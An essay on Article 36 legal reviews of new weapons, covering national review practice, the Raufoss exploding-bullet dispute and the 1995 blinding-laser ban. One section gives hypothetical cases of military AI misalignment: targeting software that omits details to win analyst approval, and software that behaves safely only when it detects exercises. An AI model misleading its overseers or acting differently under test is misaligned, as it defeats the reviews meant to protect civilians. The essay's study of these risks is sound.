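# Legal review of new weapons and its lessons for autonomous military AI

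## What the law asks of a weapons review, and what an alignment failure is

In a legal review of weapons, a state checks whether its forces could use a new weapon without breaking international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires this check, and lawyers usually call it an Article 36 review. Reviewers mostly apply international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. States also use treaties to jointly ban or restrict particular weapons, such as poison gas, blinding lasers or anti-personnel mines.

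Armed forces now buy weapons and planning tools that use artificial intelligence. These can fail in a way that older weapons rarely did, by working well towards the wrong goal. AI researchers call this an alignment failure.

### From St Petersburg to Article 36

In 1868 an international military commission met in St Petersburg, at Russia's proposal, to consider forbidding certain projectiles. The delegates agreed that their states would renounce, in wars with one another, any projectile under 400 grammes that exploded or carried an inflammable charge. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling men is enough to achieve it. A weapon that worsens the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, therefore goes beyond that aim.

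At the end of the declaration, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" about future improvements in armament. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls the declaration the first international instrument to refer to the legal assessment of emerging military technology. It is a weak precedent for weapons review, though, because the signatories left room for more talks with one another but none promised to examine its own arsenal.

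Over the following century states tried to control weapons through rules on how armies may use them and bans on particular types. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, points out that a state could avoid the rules on use by developing a weapon with different capabilities, and could avoid a ban by describing a weapon so that it fell outside the treaty's definition. McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed the forces' land equipment, sees Article 36 as the negotiators' answer in the 1970s, under which each state would monitor its own weapons as they developed. Some delegates wanted an international committee to do this instead. Their proposal failed, which McClelland thinks was inevitable because no state would give the details of its future weapons to an outside body.

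Whenever a state party to the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must itself determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must apply the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds it, so two states can review the same weapon and properly reach different answers. "New" means new to the state, so a weapon bought from an ally still needs a review even if the ally has used it for years.

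The term "means of warfare" covers more than weapons. McClelland includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a mine-clearing vehicle. McClelland would also require a review of battlefield software that analyses data and produces a target solution, but not of software that only displays where units are. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, uses similar reasoning to count Israel's Lavender and Gospel as means of warfare. Both are decision-support systems, which is software that informs a human decision (here by proposing targets) but does not carry out the attack.

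### The rules a reviewer applies

*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) describes a legal test with three steps. The reviewer first looks for a specific ban or restriction, either in a treaty that binds the state or in customary law, the unwritten rules that states widely follow and accept as law. Specific rules cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Most weapons have no specific rule, so the reviewer turns to general rules for them.

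One of these forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The word "unnecessary" means that a reviewer must compare the injury with the military purpose it serves. In 1997 the ICRC's SIrUS Project tried to settle the matter medically by proposing four criteria based on hospital data, including a death rate above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital, and effects with no proven treatment. Government experts who met in Switzerland in 2001 welcomed the attention to evidence but objected that the criteria ignored military necessity. McClelland called the criteria "only half the equation". Reviewers therefore still have to weigh injury against military purpose, with considerable discretion.

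The rule against indiscriminate weapons prohibits a weapon if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or if they cannot limit its effects as the law requires. How accurate a weapon must be depends on its task, and nobody expects an artillery shell to be as precise as a sniper's round. Lawand and colleagues tell reviewers to look at failure rates, the area a weapon covers and the danger it poses to civilians once its military purpose is over.

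Another rule protects the natural environment from "widespread, long-term and severe" damage. All three conditions must hold, so the threshold is high. McClelland took "long-term" to mean years rather than months, and expected toxic components to be the usual concern.

If no treaty or customary rule settles the case, Boulanin's third step is to consider the Martens clause. The clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawand and colleagues think a weapon could fail review on this ground alone, but Buchan finds no support for that in what states do and regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

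Passing these tests does not make every use of a weapon lawful. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues quote, separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from weapons that someone uses unlawfully. Poison is unlawful in itself, as is any weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. A precise weapon is still lawful if soldiers turn it on civilians, but that use of it is unlawful. Whether a use is lawful can depend on circumstances that a weapons review cannot settle, as in an example Buchan takes from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein. A soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because the trees rustle has probably made an indiscriminate attack. The same shots are probably lawful if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood.

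Many weapons fall between the two. They are lawful in some settings and not in others, and the reviewer can approve them with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it reliably tells combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can write those limits into the instructions that commanders receive.

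### Normal or expected use

The ICRC commentary limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use" and says that a state "is not required to foresee or analyse all possible misuses". Almost any weapon could be used unlawfully, so a review that counted every conceivable use would approve almost nothing.

"Normal" and "expected" use differ slightly. McClelland speaks of the "normal intended use", which a reviewer can learn from official papers: the concept of use (the military's declared plan for the weapon), computer models of battles, and test reports. Lawand and colleagues put more weight on "expected". In their reading, a weapon's legality depends on its design and purpose and also on how forces will probably use it on the battlefield, so a state cannot rely on the manual if it knows its gunners will ignore it.

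Either way, the reviewer has to predict how the weapon will behave, and autonomy makes that harder. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its user does not choose the specific person or object it will strike, or the exact time and place. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC therefore calls for a system that the reviewer can understand, predict and explain. Otherwise, nobody can judge how the weapon will behave in its expected circumstances of use.

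### States outside the Protocol

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja counts 174 parties and 22 non-parties, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Whether non-parties are also legally required to review new weapons is disputed.

Some lawyers think the duty to review new weapons follows from obligations that every state already has. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) presents Article 36 as a written form of the customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith, not as new law. Lawand and colleagues reason similarly that states may not use illegal weapons, so a state that takes this seriously has to check. The argument shows that checking is sensible, but it is less clear that checking is a legal duty, since a state that bought only familiar arms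 could obey every rule without ever holding a review.

The more technical argument is that Article 36 has itself become customary law. This is hard to prove because of the Baxter paradox: once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of it. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation as evidence in its own right, and the case is stronger if successive treaties repeat the rule. Buchan notes that supporters can point to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, but the Declaration is weak support because it foresaw only further talks. The larger problems, according to Buchan, are that few of the Protocol's parties are known to hold reviews at all, and that the practice of states outside it, which carries special weight here, does not support the argument.

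The United States set up a formal review procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and has told other governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that it does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) quotes a US Department of Defense reply to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which called reviews "a best practice" that customary law does not require. Israel's position is similar. In 2016 its delegate in Geneva called legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but noted that Article 36 does not bind Israel and did not call the duty customary. The Lieber Institute adds that some authorities accept a customary duty narrower than Article 36.

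Buchan also draws a narrower duty from Common Article 1, the opening article of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. The ICRC argued in 2019 that this article requires states to review new weapons. Buchan agrees within limits, because a state can hardly ensure respect for the law while it fields weapons it has not checked. But this duty arises only before a weapon is fielded and covers only IHL, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and also covers human rights and environmental law. This argument looks the strongest of all, because it does not depend on how many states hold reviews.

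The dispute has little day-to-day effect on the United States and Israel, although a government can drop a policy more easily than a treaty obligation. It matters more for the other states outside the Protocol, none of which is known to review its weapons.

### Alignment failure

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system competently pursues a result other than the one its designers or operators intended. "Pursues" here means that the system keeps choosing actions that bring about the result and adjusts them when conditions change. It does not imply that the system has desires.

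In a specification error, the stated rule or objective fails to capture what people meant, and the system does harm while following it. Suppose an army wants software that proposes important targets, and its engineers train it to maximise the share of proposals that analysts approve. The software may learn to propose cases that look simple and to leave out details that would make an analyst hesitate. The approval rate then rises, but more strikes hit the wrong people.

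Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. For example, engineers might train an armed robot boat to guard a supply ship. If the supply ship is the largest vessel in every exercise, "guard the supply ship" and "guard the largest vessel" produce the same behaviour and earn the same score. In a busy strait, the boat could then leave the supply ship to guard a larger oil tanker that is passing. It would still steer perfectly, but it could fire on a pilot launch that comes alongside the tanker.

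Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A system can have this ability without any failure. But suppose the target-proposing software can recognise an exercise because the planners always use the same map. It might flag every doubtful case in exercises and let such cases through in war, in which case its test results would be poor evidence of how it behaves in use.

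The same harm can have different causes. If the robot boat fired on the launch because its radar had broken down, that was a malfunction. If its commander ordered an attack on a launch known to be civilian, that was misuse, and the boat did what its operator wanted. A third possible cause is enemy interference. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing among the dangers that make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peace, and Buchan gives the example of an adversary who alters a school bus's appearance until a targeting system classifies it as a military transport. An alignment failure can occur even when the radar works, the enemy does nothing and the commander gives a proper order. The categories can overlap, since an enemy who discovered the boat's habit could lure it away with a large ship.

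### Intended use and unintended goals

A review judges a weapon in its normal or expected use, and the reviewer must look for alignment failures, which are departures from what people intended, in that use. The commentary excuses reviewers from foreseeing how people might abuse a weapon. But the commander who sent the robot boat to guard a supply ship was using it normally, so the review covers how the boat behaved on that mission.

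The evidence is inadequate because the concept of use describes only what the boat is for, and the test reports cover only exercises, in which it guarded the right ship. Buchan makes the general point that even if a system has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain that record technically.

The ICRC holds that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, using it amounts to "blind firing", and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A reviewer who accepts this can reject an opaque system without finding the particular fault in it. But the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about how existing law limits autonomous weapons, and it asks users to predict with "a reasonable degree of certainty". The robot boat would have seemed that predictable to anyone who watched it train.

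Buchan proposes that reviewers impose strict conditions when developers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, for example by confining it to stable environments or keeping it under direct human control. An operator with direct control could stop the boat if they noticed the problem in time. Limits on the environment work less well because a reviewer can only set them for factors that someone thought to vary in testing. These included speed, ground and weather for the machine-gun vehicle, but nobody had thought to vary the size of the supply ship for the boat.

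## National weapons reviews and the dispute over an exploding bullet

Article 36 requires a review but leaves each state to decide who carries it out and what evidence the reviewers see. Lawand and colleagues based their 2006 guide partly on the written procedures of six states. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) later described nine national systems, using governments' answers to a questionnaire. Those answers record how officials say they work, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

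### A review from start to finish

A review usually starts with a request. In the Netherlands, a branch of the armed forces that wants a new weapon or type of ammunition writes to the secretary of a review commission. Swedish agencies must report all their weapon projects to a review body called the Delegation, which can also open a review itself. This power is useful because a procurement officer who does not think of a product as a weapon will not ask for a review. In Belgium, the head of the defence ministry's legal department can decide that an item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, in which case it does not go to the review commission.

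Lawand and colleagues want states to review a weapon at the design stage, review it again as engineers test prototypes, and reach a decision before anyone signs a production contract. Otherwise a ministry could spend years paying for a weapon it cannot legally use. The United States reviews weapons before formal development and again before the first production contract. A state that buys a finished weapon should review it before signing the contract, and cannot simply adopt the opinion of the seller or another government. Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance that a product is lawful, but they will give weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government explains it or has proved reliable before.

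Who reviews weapons varies a good deal between countries. The Dutch Chief of Defence chairs a commission of senior officials responsible for law, policy, equipment and military medicine, and a working group under the commission investigates each weapon. In Sweden the government appoints lawyers, doctors, engineers and military experts to the Delegation, which is independent of the government and reviews two or three weapons a year. Its independence is limited because its engineers come from two defence agencies that must report their own projects to it. In Britain, serving military lawyers review weapons at a doctrine centre in Shrivenham, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting ‘weapon reviews’* (2016). The experts they consult must confirm the facts before the lawyers sign their advice, which another lawyer then checks. The United States has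 no central review body. An attorney reviews each weapon for the military department buying it, and often asks lawyers elsewhere in the Department of Defense whether they agree.

Reviewers need technical evidence as well as legal texts. Besides accuracy and failure rates, Lawand and colleagues suggest asking how large a wound the weapon makes, how many of the wounded would die, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the survivors. For the environment, they ask how long any damage would last and whether anyone could afford to reverse it. They also want reviewers to have the power to order tests. The US Army's chief lawyer, for example, can require a weapon's developer to carry out experiments, including studies of the wounds the weapon causes.

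Swedish and Dutch reviewers depend more on information from others. The Swedish Delegation works from documents supplied by the agency that wants the weapon, though it can ask for more if the test results look unscientific or unclear. Dutch reviewers can have the armed forces, the manufacturer or an independent institute run extra tests if time and money allow. They do not usually examine a weapon's reliability, because procurement officials already check it to protect Dutch troops. Those checks could miss a fault that endangers civilians but not the troops using the weapon.

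The review ends in a written opinion. Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it, and they have approved very few without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence, which bind the armed forces. If a Swedish project fails the review, the Delegation urges the agency to change the design, consider a different weapon or limit how soldiers use it.

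Reviewers' power to stop a weapon varies by country. In the Netherlands, the defence minister makes the final, binding decision. The Swedish Delegation only gives advice, and an agency that disagrees with it can appeal to the government. A US attorney acting alone generally cannot impose conditions on a weapon's use, but can recommend training or rules of engagement. US Navy rules forbid anyone to acquire or field a weapon without a legal review. Lawand and colleagues find it hard to see how a state could justify buying a weapon without a favourable opinion. They argue that if reviewers find that the law prohibits a weapon, the project should stop as a matter of law.

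Some states also reopen reviews. Belgian rules require a new review when relevant information appears after the first, which works only if someone notices the information and passes it on. The Dutch can approve a weapon on condition that reviewers look at it again after a set time, whether or not anyone has spotted a problem. US reviewers may take account of feedback from soldiers who use the weapon.

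### How many states hold reviews

Buchan puts the number of countries known to review new weapons at fewer than 20. That figure is from a 2019 post, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, and may be slightly out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (2024) reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for its reviewers. France had already told the ICRC by 2006 that it held reviews, under instructions it did not share. Even with a few additions, more than 150 of the Protocol's 174 parties have no known review.

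Some states may review weapons without telling anyone. Boulanin suggests that others lack the money, lawyers or engineers for reviews, and that some states without an arms industry may trust the seller to have checked. This is risky because the seller may not have joined every treaty that binds the buyer.

Finding out what reviews have achieved is even harder. None of the nine governments that answered Boulanin and Verbruggen named a weapon it had rejected. Dutch practice may partly explain this. Dutch reviewers say early on if they are going to reject a weapon, and the service can then withdraw its request or propose something else. A weapon can therefore fail without a recorded refusal. The Dutch also said they had extensively modified one opinion in 2015, but did not say which weapon it concerned.

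In Belgium, researchers at the Royal Military Academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impacts on computers. The review commission used the results to recommend safe firing distances. This suggests that reviews can change how forces use a weapon. It is much less clear whether reviewers would block a weapon that a service badly wanted, because the evidence would be in files that outsiders rarely see.

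### The Raufoss bullet

In the late 1990s a dispute about one type of ammunition made some of this evidence public. A company in Raufoss, Norway, had developed a 12.7 mm (.50 calibre) bullet for attacking helicopters and light armoured vehicles with heavy machine guns and sniper rifles. It weighs about 43.5 grammes and contains a tungsten core, incendiary material and a small explosive charge. When the bullet hits a hard surface such as an aircraft's skin, the material in its nose catches fire. Hot gas spreads back through the bullet and ignites more incendiary material and then the explosive, which breaks the casing into about fifteen burning fragments. This takes a moment, so the bullet should already be inside the aircraft when it bursts.

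Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from a 2006 article by Parks, a retired US Marine colonel. Parks wrote the US legal reviews of the bullet in 1998 and 2000 and led the US delegation in the dispute, so the article is well informed but one-sided. *The XM25 Individual Airburst Weapon System* (Ruys, 2012) draws on Parks's work but also quotes the ICRC's statements.

The bullet weighs far less than the St Petersburg Declaration's 400-gramme minimum for explosive projectiles. But armies had used small explosive and incendiary rounds throughout the twentieth century, and according to Parks, the ICRC and the government experts both accepted that the limit was obsolete. They also agreed that a bullet designed to explode on hitting a human body would be illegal. They disagreed about a bullet that was designed for use against equipment but might also explode inside a person. Parks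 says the ICRC held that the ammunition was illegal if there was any chance, in any circumstances, that a single bullet would explode inside a person.

### Two firing tests

The ICRC tested the bullet in 1998 by firing it into blocks of glycerine soap, a common substitute for flesh in such tests. It concluded that the bullet would often detonate inside a person instead of passing through, and more often if the person wore body armour. Several armies already had the bullet in service.

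Parks saw photographs of the blocks that December and argued that the ICRC had mistaken the cavities in them for signs of explosions. A fast bullet pushes flesh aside for an instant, and the flesh then springs back, but soap keeps the cavity at its widest. An ordinary bullet of the same calibre would have left similar cavities. If the Raufoss bullets had really exploded, Parks added, the blocks would have disintegrated.

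Parks also objected to the distance and the depth of the target. The ICRC fired the bullet at full speed from 100 metres, but it is mainly meant to hit equipment 500 to 1,500 metres away, and it slows down over that distance. The blocks were 50 centimetres long, whereas an average man of military age is about 30 centimetres thick, so three blocks in a row were as deep as five men standing close together. Depth mattered because the bullet bursts after a delay. As Ruys points out, if it burst 35 centimetres behind the surface it first struck, it would already have left a human body.

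In March 1999 the ICRC invited experts from the four countries that made the bullet (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) to a meeting in Geneva. The experts unanimously rejected the ICRC's test method and demanded another test. In September they met at a firing range in Thun, Switzerland, with ICRC staff observing. The testers reduced the bullet's speed for some shots, to imitate a shot from 500 metres, and fired others at full speed. They used ballistic gelatin as well as soap. Gelatin is elastic, like most human tissue, and Parks considers it the more accurate material.

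| | ICRC test, 1998 | Thun test, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 m | 100 m |
| Bullet speed | Full | Reduced to imitate 500 m, with some shots at full speed |
| Target | Soap | Soap and gelatin |
| Bullets made in | 1989 and 1994 | 1989 and 1994 |
| Testers' conclusion | Often detonates in a human body | Possible late bursts in six of 18 shots, and early bursts in two full-speed shots |

Parks writes that no bullet exploded in soap or gelatin at reduced speed, or in gelatin at full speed. But the Swiss defence ministry's report described possible late "deflagration" in six of eighteen shots, and early deflagration in two shots at full speed. Deflagration is very rapid burning, which is how this bullet normally bursts. If Parks is right about the gelatin, the two early bursts must have been in soap. The government experts were not greatly concerned about the possible late bursts, because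 by then the bullet had gone through soap equivalent to three men.

In 2001 the ICRC stated that half the shots in the two tests had exploded, which Parks calls "wholly at odds" with the results. The ICRC's figure is not far from the Swiss count, which gives eight possible bursts in eighteen shots, or 44 per cent, if the two early bursts were among the eighteen. Much of the disagreement about Thun therefore concerned which bursts should count as explosions in a human body.

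Norway's defence research institute disputed even the Swiss count. In 2004, after questions from members of parliament, its research director Bjarne Haugstad studied the smudges that some bullets had left inside the second and third soap blocks. He concluded that the smudges came from gas released by the burning nose, and that the explosive would have burst later, beyond all three blocks. His explanation is plausible, because the nose is supposed to ignite first. But it also means that soap had started the process that ends in an explosion, without the bullet hitting any hard surface.

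### How the test decided the legal answer

Reviewers would probably find the bullet lawful if they tested it only at long range and ignored anything that happened beyond the depth of a human body, but they could find it unlawful under the ICRC's strict standard if they fired from 100 metres and treated every burst as relevant. The choice of distance depended on what they took to be normal or expected use. Parks relied on the bullet's main purpose, damaging distant equipment, but also wrote that neither law nor US doctrine prohibited soldiers from deliberately shooting people with it. If so, a sniper might well fire it at someone 100 metres away, and the US experts had a weak case for dismissing the 100-metre tests as invalid.

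Body armour is a bigger problem for the US position. The bullet ignites when it strikes something hard, and many soldiers wear armour. Parks does not mention any shots through armour in his account of the Thun test.

Parks had a stronger argument about the target material, since bullets fired into gelatin at full speed did not explode, though the article does not give the number of shots. Another objection was that both tests used old ammunition containing the explosive PETN, which was too sensitive and was replaced by the manufacturer in 1997. That is a good reason not to judge newer bullets by the results, but armies that had bought the older ones still needed to know how they behaved.

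The legal standard also affects how many shots a test needs. Ruys cites the lawyer William Boothby, who would judge a bullet by its "usual or normal effect", because even a rare malfunction is foreseeable. A small test can be informative under that standard, but it could never prove the bullet lawful under the ICRC's. A bullet that explodes in 15 per cent of shots would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through eighteen shots without exploding.

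On the published evidence, the bullet probably does not often explode in an unprotected person at long range. The evidence is much less reassuring for short range and for people in body armour.

### How the dispute ended

The ICRC took the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. In its 2001 paper for the parties, *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration*, the ICRC returned to the 1868 ban and urged states to suspend production and export of such bullets until redesign and testing had ensured that they could not explode inside a person.

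The United States opposed the proposal at the CCW's review conference that December, which was enough to block it because CCW parties decide by consensus. A Norwegian diplomat, Martin Sorby, told the meeting that the ammunition "fully complies with the requirements of international law", and Parks reports that no government disagreed. The conference took note of the ICRC's report and invited states to consider it, but nothing further happened.

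In 2006 the ICRC repeated that the bullet could explode in a person at short range or after hitting body armour. This time it proposed no action against the bullet and acknowledged that some states had drawn different conclusions from their own tests. It asked them only to confirm that soldiers must not fire at people with bullets that explode within the human body. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) presents this prohibition as a rule of customary law. Ruys reads it as a limit on using such bullets against people, so an army could keep them for use against vehicles and aircraft.

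A reviewer could have made that limit a condition of approval, as Dutch reviewers attach conditions to most weapons. The United States did not adopt the limit. Parks says that Australian and Belgian reviewers also found the bullet lawful, and that more than two dozen countries had it by 2006.

### Should governments publish their reviews?

Governments rarely give outsiders this much detail about a weapon's tests. Sweden lets the public request unclassified review documents. In the Netherlands, only officials who need a review can read it. Accounts of US practice conflict. Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that most US reviews were unclassified and available to the public under the Freedom of Information Act, while Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the records were classified. The Protocol requires its parties to share their review procedures with one another, but not their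 findings.

States have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. A review may describe how forces plan to use a weapon or where the weapon performs badly, information that would help an enemy. It may also contain a manufacturer's trade secrets, and companies might share less with reviewers if they expected their data to become public. Boulanin accepts that states may not want to reveal individual reviews and asks them to share their procedures instead, so that others can learn how to set up a review.

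But publishing procedures does not show that anyone followed them. The campaign group Article 36, named after the Protocol's provision, drew attention to a *Guardian* report on one British case. Nick Harvey, then armed forces minister, had told MPs that a Ministry of Defence review had found depleted uranium weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, but no such review had taken place. Harvey apologised for what he called an error made in good faith and ordered officials to carry one out. If the ministry had routinely published even a list of its reviews, an MP could have spotted the mistake at once.

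Secrecy also makes it hard to challenge a review that did take place. The ICRC could dispute the legality of the Raufoss bullet because it could test the bullet itself. Few outsiders can test a missile or a military computer system. The argument over the bullet also depended on small details of the tests, and Parks complained that the ICRC's representative had not disclosed the length of the soap blocks used. Critics of a secret government review have even less information about how the weapon was tested.

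For ammunition, a government could publish the distance, target material, age of the bullets and number of shots in a test without revealing much of military value. That would let outside experts judge whether the test was fair. Publishing test conditions is harder for software, because an enemy could study the list to find conditions that nobody had tried. A list of the ships in the robot boat's exercises, for example, could reveal its weakness. The ministry could instead show such a list to allied reviewers or to a parliamentary committee cleared to read secret documents.

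## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

Several armies were already using the Raufoss bullet when the ICRC objected to it. Objections to blinding lasers came before any army had fielded them in large numbers, as far as outsiders could tell, and in 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed to ban them. Yet US military lawyers had considered such lasers in 1988 and found them lawful.

### The Army's case for antipersonnel lasers

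Parks, who later reviewed the Raufoss bullet, drafted the opinion, and the Army's chief lawyer, Major General Hugh Overholt, signed it in September 1988. The ICRC has republished it as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). Parks asked whether soldiers could lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy on purpose, and did not review a particular weapon.

Lasers are especially dangerous to the eye because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which concentrates the energy by a factor of about 100,000. A beam too weak to hurt the skin can therefore burn the retina or make it bleed. From farther away, the same beam may only dazzle the person it hits.

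No treaty mentioned lasers, so Parks applied the general rule against unnecessary suffering and compared lasers with other weapons that soldiers face. Shell fragments, bullets and mines also blind people, and they often kill, so Parks considered laser injuries "more humane". The law does not require wounds to heal when a war ends. US government disability tables also rated blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities.

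Parks thought a ban would make the law contradict itself. Under the ban, troops aiming a laser rangefinder at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but they could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. This is less odd than Parks suggested, because the law often treats deliberate and incidental harm differently, as in Ruys's reading of the rule about exploding bullets.

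Parks also pointed out that other governments had repeatedly declined to restrict lasers, and argued that nobody would need a new rule if blinding were already illegal. That does not follow, since states sometimes write down a rule they think already exists in order to end an argument about it. Sweden later gave this reason for wanting a treaty.

### Sweden, Switzerland and the medical evidence

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the idea, while most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take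 care when developing new weapons.

Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, took part in the later negotiations. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on the technology, the injuries and the law. Its question-and-answer paper, *Blinding laser weapons*, gives the main medical arguments. About 60 per cent of war casualties survive and recover fully, but when a laser destroys the central retina, the damage is permanent. Surgeons can sometimes repair damage nearer the edge if they operate within about 48 hours. Goggles block only the wavelengths their makers expect, and blocking every wavelength would leave the wearer unable to see.

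The 60 per cent figure is a little misleading, because it compares the average war wound with one of the worst. Defenders of lasers preferred to compare blindness with death. The ICRC replied that lasers would be used alongside guns, not instead of them. An attacker could not tell from a distance whether a beam had blinded someone, so would probably shoot as well, and a blinded soldier would be easier to hit. This is a good answer to Parks's claim that lasers are more humane, at least for ordinary combat.

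At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries joined six of the scientists. They disagreed about whether deliberate blinding was already illegal, but most wanted a treaty on it. In 1995 the ICRC went further and declared that blinding as a method of warfare was already illegal. In *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, Carnahan (1996) called this the first time the ICRC had publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as illegal, and thought the ICRC was wrong. Carnahan was one of the Air Force lawyers who had agreed with the 1988 memorandum.

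Carnahan relied on the usual test, which compares the injury a weapon causes with its military purpose. However terrible blindness is, a lawyer applying that test must still ask what the army gains by causing it. By the time Carnahan's article appeared, the Pentagon had been forced to ask that question about its own lasers.

### The Pentagon changes its policy

Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (May 1995) identified ten US programmes, most of them little known even within the armed forces. The Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was closest to full production. It weighed 19 kilograms and fitted onto an M-16 rifle, and the Army described it as a device for disrupting enemy sights and sensors. But if a soldier pointed it at someone using binoculars, the lenses would concentrate the beam on that person's eye.

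The Army had told a journalist that the LCMS lacked the energy to blind troops "at tactically significant ranges". The public learned of the danger because the Freedom of Information Act required the Army to release its 1994 legal review to Human Rights Watch. In the review, Army lawyers wrote that the LCMS could permanently blind someone using binoculars at up to 1,000 metres. They approved it anyway, as a weapon against optics with an "ancillary" effect on people.

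Military support for the lasers was also weak. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (September 1995), Human Rights Watch noted that the user of a laser often cannot see whether it has hit, whereas a rifleman usually can see whether a shot has. After the Pentagon sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, the commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade troops to dazzle people with them. In July, 51 members of Congress urged the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding.

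On 1 September Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed talks on a treaty. The Army had awarded a contract for the first LCMS units the day before. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Arkin describes months of emotional argument inside the Pentagon before the decision.

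Lodal's remark also matters for the legal dispute, because if an army has no need to blind people, Carnahan's own test leaves very little to weigh against a permanent injury. The Army's lawyers had compared lasers with other weapons, but their review would have been more demanding if they had asked commanders what deliberate blinding would achieve that a rifle could not.

A review of one state's weapon also tends to leave out what will happen when other states copy it. The US Marine Corps wanted a laser partly because it feared that enemy lasers would blind its own troops. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a blinding laser at an arms fair in the Philippines, and Doswald-Beck thinks this helped convince governments that the weapons were real. The ICRC warned that lasers, once mass-produced, would cost no more than ordinary rifles. Each LCMS still cost $85,000 or more, according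 to Human Rights Watch, but the warning gave rich armies a reason to give up an advantage they might soon lose.

### The wording of Protocol IV

The CCW's review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Its main business was landmines, and delegates set aside four half-day sessions for lasers. They adopted Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons, by consensus on 13 October.

Article 1 forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons that are "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as "their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The American delegation, which had proposed "specifically designed", said the phrase covered a weapon with several purposes if one of them was to blind. But the French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American explanation into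 the text. Without the added words about combat functions, a manufacturer might have escaped the ban by giving a blinding laser a second function, such as damaging cameras.

The ban protects "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. A person looking through binoculars or a gunsight has enhanced vision. The American delegation wanted this limit so that armies could keep lasers that attack optical equipment. Human Rights Watch had already criticised the same phrase in Perry's policy as a way to protect the LCMS.

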